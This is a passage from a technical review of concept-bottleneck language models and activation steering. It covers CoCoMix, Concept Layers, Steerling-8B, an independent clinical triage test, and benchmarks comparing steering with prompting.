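1. GPT-2 reads the text, and the autoencoder turns the hidden state of its sixth layer into concept values.
2. A gradient estimates how much each concept influences GPT-2's prediction of the actual next token. The four concepts with the highest scores become the labels.
3. The new model computes a score $z$ for each of the 32,768 concepts from its own hidden state in an early layer, the fourth or the sixth. A concept loss with a weight of 0.1 trains it to give the four labelled concepts high scores.
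4. The model keeps its 32 highest scores and compresses them into one vector, $\hat{c} = W\,\text{TopK}(z) + b$. It inserts this vector into the sequence after the hidden state at that position, and the remaining layers read both.

CoCoMix isn't a bottleneck, because the ordinary hidden states continue alongside the inserted vectors and later layers can use or ignore the concepts. For 5.8% of the concepts in the 386-million-parameter model, the weights in $W$ were almost 0, so changing the value of one of those concepts would have almost no effect.

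After training on 20 billion tokens, CoCoMix had 2% to 3% lower perplexity than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters. The smallest CoCoMix model scored 24.7 against the ordinary model's 25.3, and the largest scored 13.9 against 14.3. At the largest size, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.7% for CoCoMix and 48.7% for the ordinary model. In a longer run on 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity with 21.5% fewer tokens.

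Part of the explanation is that the new model learns from GPT-2 as well as from the text. Knowledge distillation, the usual way of learning from an older model, trains the new model to copy the old one's next-token probabilities. It lowered the largest model's perplexity only from 14.3 to 14.2. A small model's probabilities are of little use to a model that already predicts better, but the concepts behind them may still be useful.

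CoCoMix needs fewer training tokens, but it doesn't save computation. In the largest model, 18 of the 24 layers process twice as many positions because of the inserted vectors. By a rough count, each token takes about 1.7 times as much computation, so training on 21.5% fewer tokens would still take about a third more. To check whether the extra computation alone caused the gain, Tack and colleagues inserted a learned vector with no concept content at every position of a small model. CoCoMix did better than this model, so the concepts contribute something to the gain.

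For steering, the team multiplies one concept's score by a constant between −10 and 10. Their examples use six named concepts. When the model completed a sentence about the best platform for buying tickets, raising the concept for website addresses produced "Ticketmaster.com", while raising the concept for months and years produced "the end of the year" and then broken sentences. They also raised each concept in GPT-2's own autoencoder to see whether the same subject appeared, a sensible test of whether a name still fits in the new model. The subjects didn't always match. Given an opening about concept modelling, raising the "phone" concept made GPT-2 write about Android devices, but the CoCoMix model wrote about a relational database. These too are selected examples without scores, and they don't show how often steering succeeds or how it affects perplexity.

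### Concept Layers

TopK models and CoCoMix both require training a new model. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, instead insert a projection between two layers of a trained model. They also start from the names, which are English Wikipedia categories such as "Economy" and "Cuisine". For each category, they run a short text representing it, such as its name, through the layers before the projection. They scale the resulting hidden state to length 1 and use it as the concept's direction.

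The layer multiplies the hidden state $l$ by a table $M$ that has one direction in each row, which gives one value per concept. It then converts the values back into a hidden state using the pseudo-inverse $M^{+}$, which finds the smallest state that has those values:

$$l' = M^{+} M\, l$$

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 2, 5), the direction for "politics" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "sport" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The concept values are 3 and 3.4, and the layer passes on (3, 2, 0). Both directions are zero in the third position, so the 5 is lost. The layer is a strict bottleneck, like Koh's original, with no side channel.

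The example also shows a hazard in changing a value by hand. If a user sets "politics" to 0 and leaves "sport" at 3.4, the layer returns (0, 4.25, 0). The second number has more than doubled, although the user asked only for less politics. Because the two directions overlap, the second number must increase to keep "sport" at 3.4.

Bidusa and Markovitch choose 100 concepts by automatically searching Wikipedia's category tree for categories whose values vary widely across a sample of texts. The search produces odd lists. The one for Yelp reviews, which they describe as having "minimal noise", includes "Potato museums" and "Germanic religion" as well as "Economy", "Cuisine" and "Pubs". They then retrain the layers after the cut to reproduce the original model's internal vectors, a step they call welding.

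They tested the method on a six-layer model that turns a sentence into a vector of 384 numbers and doesn't write text. A classifier trained on top of it scored 91.6% on AGnews, 90.8% on Yelp and 98.3% on DBpedia. Adding concept layers changed these scores by at most half a point, and the best version on each dataset scored slightly higher than the original. When they didn't retrain the classifier, accuracy on Yelp fell by 1 to 3 points.

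A hundred numbers are enough to choose among two to fourteen labels but not to choose the next word, as Sun's team argued when they gave CB-LLM a side channel. Bidusa and Markovitch leave text generation to future work, so they report no perplexity. They test steering only in a short demonstration on the Yelp classifier, where turning down "Economy" changed the label of some reviews that complained about prices from negative to positive. They give a few examples but don't count how many reviews flipped or how many of those had nothing to do with price.

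### Steerling-8B's unnamed units

Some of Steerling-8B's units were named before training and others afterwards, because about 101,000 of them learned without labels. To interpret these, Guide Labs used each unit's embedding to identify the tokens whose logits it raises most. If the tokens share a recognisable theme, that theme becomes the unit's name. The company says this revealed thousands of new concepts. One unit favours British spellings, another favours the word for "you" in six languages, and others separate spelled-out numbers from digits. One responds to misprints, and another to garbled characters left by faulty text encoding.

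Units in TopK models are named after the tokens that activate them, whereas these names come from the tokens that a unit promotes. Promoted tokens are more useful for steering because they show what raising the unit will do, but they give little information about when the unit is active. A unit that promotes British spellings might be active in British newspapers, in any formal prose, or only after a word such as "colour" has appeared. Someone using the unit to explain an output would need to know which.

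Guide Labs compared the named and unnamed units using a coherence score computed from the model's own vectors. Scores mostly fell between 0.35 and 0.45 for the named units and between 0.20 and 0.30 for the unnamed ones. A language model then rated each unit from 0 to 10 after reading its top tokens and label. Both groups typically scored 7 to 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness.

The company concludes that the unnamed units are less coherent but "maybe similarly crisp". These ratings are weak evidence for the names, because the unnamed units' labels were written from the same top tokens that the judge saw. A good rating means only that the label summarises those tokens well, because the check doesn't use any text in which the unit was active.

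Guide Labs also drew a two-dimensional map of all the embeddings, in which named and unnamed units occupy neighbouring but distinct regions, and took this as confirmation that the two kinds differ in structure. But the architecture alone would probably separate the two groups, whatever they meant, because the unnamed embeddings are all combinations of the same 256 vectors and the named ones aren't.

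The British spelling unit might be an unusually good control. Turning up a topic pushes topic words into places where they don't fit, but "colour" fits wherever "color" does. If "color" has a logit of 8 and "colour" has 5, adding 6 to the logit of "colour" makes it about 20 times as likely as "color". The same increase would have little effect where "colour" starts far behind the words that fit the sentence. Madsen and colleagues say their steering method also works on unnamed units, but their published scores come from concepts with names and descriptions.

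### Choosing when to name

The strongest argument for naming units before training is that the names can then be tested. Steerling-8B's developer can use the labels to measure how well the named units detect their concepts, even if a program wrote those labels. No comparable figure exists for "British spelling" or for TopK's "work" unit. Some units named after training would be easy to test, since a word list can identify British spellings and a short program can find garbled characters. Testing a unit called "science" or "aggressive tone" would require someone to label text, though only for the units that matter to them.

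A list written in advance also stays the same from one model to the next. Madsen and colleagues point out that many different models can fit the same data equally well, each with its own internal organisation, and that a fixed list gives them all a common set of concepts. This applies only to the named units. Guide Labs objects to sparse autoencoders because a hidden state can be divided up in endless ways and nothing favours one of them. The same is largely true of Steerling-8B's unnamed units, because the reconstruction loss determines only their sum. A second training run might not produce a British spelling unit, and Guide Labs would have to name the units again. CoCoMix partly avoids this problem because its three model sizes all learned the same 32,768 concepts from one autoencoder.

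Naming units before training also guarantees a unit for every listed concept, although a third of Steerling-8B's named units didn't respond to steering after the main run. A developer who names units after training is limited to the concepts the model learned and may find no unit for one they need, such as tenancy law.

Late naming is better at finding concepts that a list leaves out. A language model that tags passages by subject is unlikely to tag their spelling or encoding errors, so the Atlas process would rarely produce such concepts, however many documents it covered. A developer could add the concepts found by late naming to the next list. For example, after finding the British spelling unit, the developer could use a program to label the whole corpus for British spelling with very little compute, and the next model could have a named unit for it.

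## Outside tests: clinical triage, and comparison with prompting

The developers of concept-bottleneck models ran nearly all the steering tests described so far. The main independent test of Steerling-8B came in March 2026, a month after Guide Labs released the weights. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language models' mistakes in medical triage, which means spotting which patients need urgent attention. They overwrote Steerling-8B's named units and tried three other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model from Alibaba. Overwriting the units didn't help, but that may be largely due to the test rather than to concept bottlenecks.

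### Four hundred patient cases

A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of these contain a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction, a drug interaction or a breach of privacy. The other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of them contain a hazard. Three physicians judged every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus. In total, 144 cases contain a hazard and 256 do not.

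The model received a prompt to act as a triage assistant, identify any hazard and recommend an action. A program then searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911", "ambulance" or "within 24 hours" and counted any match as detecting a hazard.

Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 35%, and raised false alarms on 78 of the 256 harmless cases, or 30%. Flagging a third of the cases at random would do about as well. On the real messages, the model flagged 4 of 12 hazards and 62 of 188 harmless messages, 33% of each. The model therefore had almost no skill at this task for steering to build on.

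One reason may be the version of the model. Basu's team cites Guide Labs' announcement of the base model and lists version 0.1.2 of the company's package, so they almost certainly tested the base model. A base model has learned to continue text but, unlike the Qwen model, hasn't been tuned to follow instructions like those in the triage prompt.

The keyword search adds errors of its own. The prompt offers "call 911" and "contact doctor" as examples of actions, but only "call 911" is on the keyword list. A model that merely repeated the prompt, or wrote that there was no need to call 911, would therefore get credit for detecting a hazard, while one that answered "contact doctor" would not. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the search misses advice phrased in the third person. A refined version raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 73%, and Steerling's from 35% to 43%, with false alarms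 on 33% of harmless cases. They argue that the flaw doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but it still makes a real improvement harder to detect.

### Overwriting the hazard units

For each case, Basu's team overwrote the 20 units whose average values differed most between hazards Steerling had caught and hazards it had missed, leaving that case out of the averages. They held all 20 units at the same value (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) while the model wrote its answer. In two other settings, they set each unit to its average or its 95th percentile among the caught cases. As a control, they overwrote 20 random units.

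The published results cover only the 132 hazards the physician wrote. Unsteered, Steerling had caught 47 of them and missed 85.

| | Misses fixed (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) | Hazards caught afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard units at 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard units at their 95th percentile | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random units at 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

At all five fixed values, the hazard units lost at least as many correct detections as they gained. Basu and colleagues rate 0, which switches the units off, as the best of the five. Random units did slightly better than the hazard units. McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where two settings give different results, gave a p-value of 0.84 for this comparison. If the two kinds of unit were equally useful, a difference at least this large would turn up 84% of the time.

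In the control, setting 20 random units to 0 changed the verdict on 55 of the 132 hazards. It should have changed almost nothing, because a named unit's average value across all the cases was only about 0.0001. The cause was probably chance. According to the study's settings, the program drew each token at random according to its probability, so a tiny change in the logits could lead to a different answer. With random units at 0, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had first missed and 38% of those it had first caught, so the first verdict hardly predicted the second. Running the unsteered model several times would show how often its verdicts change without any steering, but Basu and colleagues report no such control, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 17 corrections and 25 losses came from the hazard units.

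The choice of units was also weak. The team ranked units by the absolute difference in activation between caught and missed cases, so some of the 20 may have been more active in the missed cases. Holding all 20 at 1 would push those units the wrong way. The differences were tiny, with the overwritten units averaging 0.053 in cases the model had caught and 0.051 in cases it had missed.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the named units contributing almost nothing to the output, because 99.92% of their values were below 0.01. That doesn't follow, because Madsen and colleagues limited each position to its 32 most active named units, or 0.09% of the list. Nearly all values should therefore be close to 0 even if the few active units matter a great deal. To measure the units' influence, Basu and colleagues would have had to multiply the values by the units' weights on particular words.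 Their other suggestion, that the information bypasses the named units, is more plausible, since Steerling's output head also receives the unnamed units and the residual, which the paper's equations leave out.

The team tested only one of Steerling's controls. They overwrote units in the concept module, whereas Guide Labs injects concept embeddings into earlier layers in its own steering tests. Overwriting a unit for allergic reactions might add talk of allergies without adding the advice to call an ambulance. Basu and colleagues describe the list as 33,732 medical concepts, but it covers every subject in Guide Labs' general corpus and may have no unit for "this patient needs help today". The team also chose units only by statistics, though a user would choose them by name.

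The study is good evidence that overwriting statistically chosen units doesn't fix triage in the base model, but weak evidence about Steerling's steering in general. No replication seems to have appeared yet.

### Steering vectors and probes in an ordinary model

Qwen started out better at triage. It flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 harmless cases (16%). Basu's team tried to correct its 79 misses.

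Basu and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle of the network and found 3,695 units whose values differed significantly between hazards and harmless cases. They set the 20 most strongly associated units to their average in the caught cases, and then to twice that. Neither setting changed any verdicts, and editing random units didn't either. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor. It had 16,384 units but only 62,662 training examples, fewer than four per unit, and about 1,455 of its units were active at each token, which isn't very sparse. The edits may also have been too small to matter.

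Adding steering vectors to the hidden states while the model writes worked better. The team took the average hidden state over the hazards Qwen had caught, subtracted the average over those it had missed, and scaled the result to length 1. Adding ten times this vector at layer 23 fixed 19 of the 79 misses and lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. A similar vector at layer 22, added at half that strength, fixed 16 and lost 5. At a strength of 1, both vectors lost as many detections as they gained.

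There are three reasons for caution about the best result. The team derived the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they don't mention holding any back. They also ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at the same strength, though at half that strength a random vector fixed 3 misses and lost 9 detections. Finally, the correction figures cover only hazards. A vector that made Qwen tell every patient to call a doctor would fix every miss, and its false alarms would appear only in the harmless cases.

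Basu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell hazards from harmless cases using Qwen's hidden states. On cases left out of its training, the probe had an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC that Guide Labs reports for its named units. Basu and colleagues compared this result with Qwen's sensitivity of 45.1% and reported a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does.

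The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases, while the sensitivity is the share of hazards that received a yes, so accuracy would be a fairer comparison. Even with the original keyword list, the probe was more accurate than Qwen's answers, classifying 96% of the cases correctly compared with 70%.

The probe may also have had an easier task than triage. Two thirds of the physician's cases contain a hazard, but only 6% of the real messages do, and the two sets are probably worded quite differently. A classifier given only the set each case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already reached 96.4% at Qwen's first layer, where the model has done little processing, so the wording alone may explain most of its success. Testing the probe on the physician's cases alone would show how much of the score reflects medical knowledge. The team didn't train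 a probe on Steerling, so the gap, whatever its true size, has been shown only for Qwen.

Basu and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for direct evidence that people can use an interpretability tool to correct errors, rather than assume it from the model's design. They also suggest using a separate probe to flag doubtful cases for human review. Both recommendations are sensible even if the gap is smaller than they report.

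### AxBench: the comparison with prompting

A user can get text about sport by asking for it, so whether steering is worth the trouble depends on how it compares with prompting. Sun and colleagues didn't make that comparison for CB-LLM. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) set up the standard test for ordinary models in *AxBench*. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and intervened at two layers of each.

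The test works as follows:

1. Wu's team took 500 concept descriptions for each layer from a public collection of labelled autoencoder units.
2. For each concept, they collected 144 training examples. In half, a stronger language model had answered an instruction while working in the concept. The other half were ordinary answers from the model under test.
3. Each method used these examples or the concept's description to produce a way of steering the model.
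4. The steered model answered ten everyday instructions, and the team tried 14 steering strengths. Five instructions served to pick the best strength for each concept, and the other five to measure the result.
5. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three is the overall score, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

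The instruction score makes this a harder test than Guide Labs' own, in which the model only had to continue a prompt. The two sets of scores aren't comparable.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well the methods detect a concept in text, again using AUROC. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes a prompt asking for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
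| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the hidden states | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average hidden states without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
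| Autoencoder unit | Uses the unit that the description came from | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder unit, reselected | Uses the unit that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction that a trained classifier relies on | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored much higher than ReFT-r1, and the gap was wider on the larger Gemma model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at one layer and 0.40 at the other. Even prompting was far from perfect, though. Its average of 0.894 out of 2 could mean that about 45% of the answers were perfect and the rest failed completely on one of the three scores.

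The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Reselecting the autoencoder unit raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. CB-LLM without adversarial training also detected concepts well and steered poorly. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering, and it was by far the best of the methods that steer along one direction. This gives some support to the idea behind concept-bottleneck models, which also train their units for both, but the support is indirect because Wu and colleagues didn't test such a model.

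The benchmark may be unfair to autoencoders because its concepts are descriptions that software wrote for autoencoder units, and some of those descriptions are poor. If a description is wrong, the unit it came from will fail the test, but any method that works from the description can still pass. Wu and colleagues accept that their result partly reflects poor descriptions.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled autoencoder units using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They matched each tag to the unit whose activity best predicted it, then set the strength separately for each unit. On the larger Gemma, the relabelled units steered almost as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting, though they nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone. The selection made the task easier, because the method removed rare tags and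 units that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches for each forum. A user who needs a particular concept might find no unit for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with these units "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

A similar study would be easier to run on Steerling-8B, whose units have names from the start, although software wrote those names too.

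### How newer methods change the ranking

The strongest challenge to prompting comes from Bao, Li and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* describes two changes to how steering vectors for AxBench concepts are trained and applied. The first is to learn the vector's strength along with its direction, so nobody has to search for it afterwards. On the smaller Gemma, a vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.072, and one trained with a learned strength scored 0.736. The second is to add the vector only to a few tokens of the prompt, with no steering while the model generates text.

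The table compares prompting with their best vectors. It also shows the share of school arithmetic problems that each model solved while steered towards an unrelated concept.

| | Steering, Gemma 2B | Steering, Gemma 9B | Steering, Qwen 32B | Arithmetic, Gemma 2B | Arithmetic, Gemma 9B | Arithmetic, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
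| Vector at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Vector at a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

The prompt-only vector beats prompting on two of the three models, by 0.105 and 0.042 points, and loses on the third by 0.170. So prompting is no longer always best on AxBench, but it still does less harm to other abilities. Models steered with vectors added at every token wrote fluently enough to score well on AxBench but could hardly do arithmetic. This is a concern for Steerling-8B, whose method also adds its vector at every position the model has yet to fill. Guide Labs' steering scores cover only the concept and the quality of the prose, and nobody has published how well Steerling reasons while being steered.

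Bao's team also found that steering vectors held up better than prompting when the user's instruction included a request to avoid the concept. A company that wants a behaviour to hold when users argue against it might therefore prefer a vector. The vectors added at every token resisted best, but they also ruined arithmetic.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce a second benchmark, SteerEval, and find a clearer lead for prompting. SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For example, the model should sound enthusiastic at the first level, use celebratory emphasis at the second, and include the word "hooray" at the third. As in AxBench, a language model scores the answers, but on a scale from 0 to 4. On the larger Gemma, prompting averaged 3.10, or 3.12 with three examples in the prompt, while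 the best vectors averaged 2.56.

The gap widens with the level of detail. Prompting scored about 3 at every level. Those vectors scored 2.94 at the first level but only 1.72 at the third, and difference-in-means vectors fell from 2.76 to 0.07. This is encouraging for steering broad topics and moods, which is what most of Steerling's and CB-LLM's units are for, but discouraging for exact requirements. A concept bottleneck might do better than a vector at the third level, because a unit connected directly to the output head could raise the logit of "hooray" by any amount, though it would also raise it where the word doesn't fit.

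Two other new methods are designed to keep interventions small. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) adjusts individual neurons spread over many layers. On AxBench, adjusting about a thousand neurons steers roughly as well as recent vectors that change every number in a hidden state. Across 150 successfully steered concepts in the larger Gemma, the team found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80% of the interventions. A model may need these neurons to express any concept. If so, switching on a unit for one concept may not be enough by itself, which could help explain why a third of Steerling's named units did not respond to steering until Guide Labs trained the model to respond.

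In *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026), Zhu and Zhu add an existing steering vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continue for a few more tokens, and then stop steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less damage to the models' general abilities. They describe the trade-off between control and general ability as competitive with prompting, and better in some settings.

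Their explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model computing one token draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens. A prompt adds tokens for later ones to draw on. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for one attention head and under certain conditions, a suitable change to an existing token's hidden state has exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. The proof covers a single layer with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model. It may explain why a brief early push can last, since later tokens keep drawing on the altered state.

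CB-LLM and Steerling's overwriting function can't work this way. Both act after the last layer, where no attention remains, so they have to be applied at every word. Steerling's injection into earlier layers can work this way, and Guide Labs could test a version that stops after the first few tokens.

Neither AxBench nor SteerEval includes a concept-bottleneck model, and Bao and colleagues didn't add one to their AxBench comparison. Such models are hard to include because both benchmarks test ways of steering a given model towards concepts chosen in advance, while a concept bottleneck is a different model with its own list of concepts. The practical solution would be to take concepts from Steerling's list and compare injection, overwriting, prompting, and a difference-in-means vector from a few dozen examples, all on Steerling itself. So far Guide Labs has published only the comparison between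 injection and prompting.
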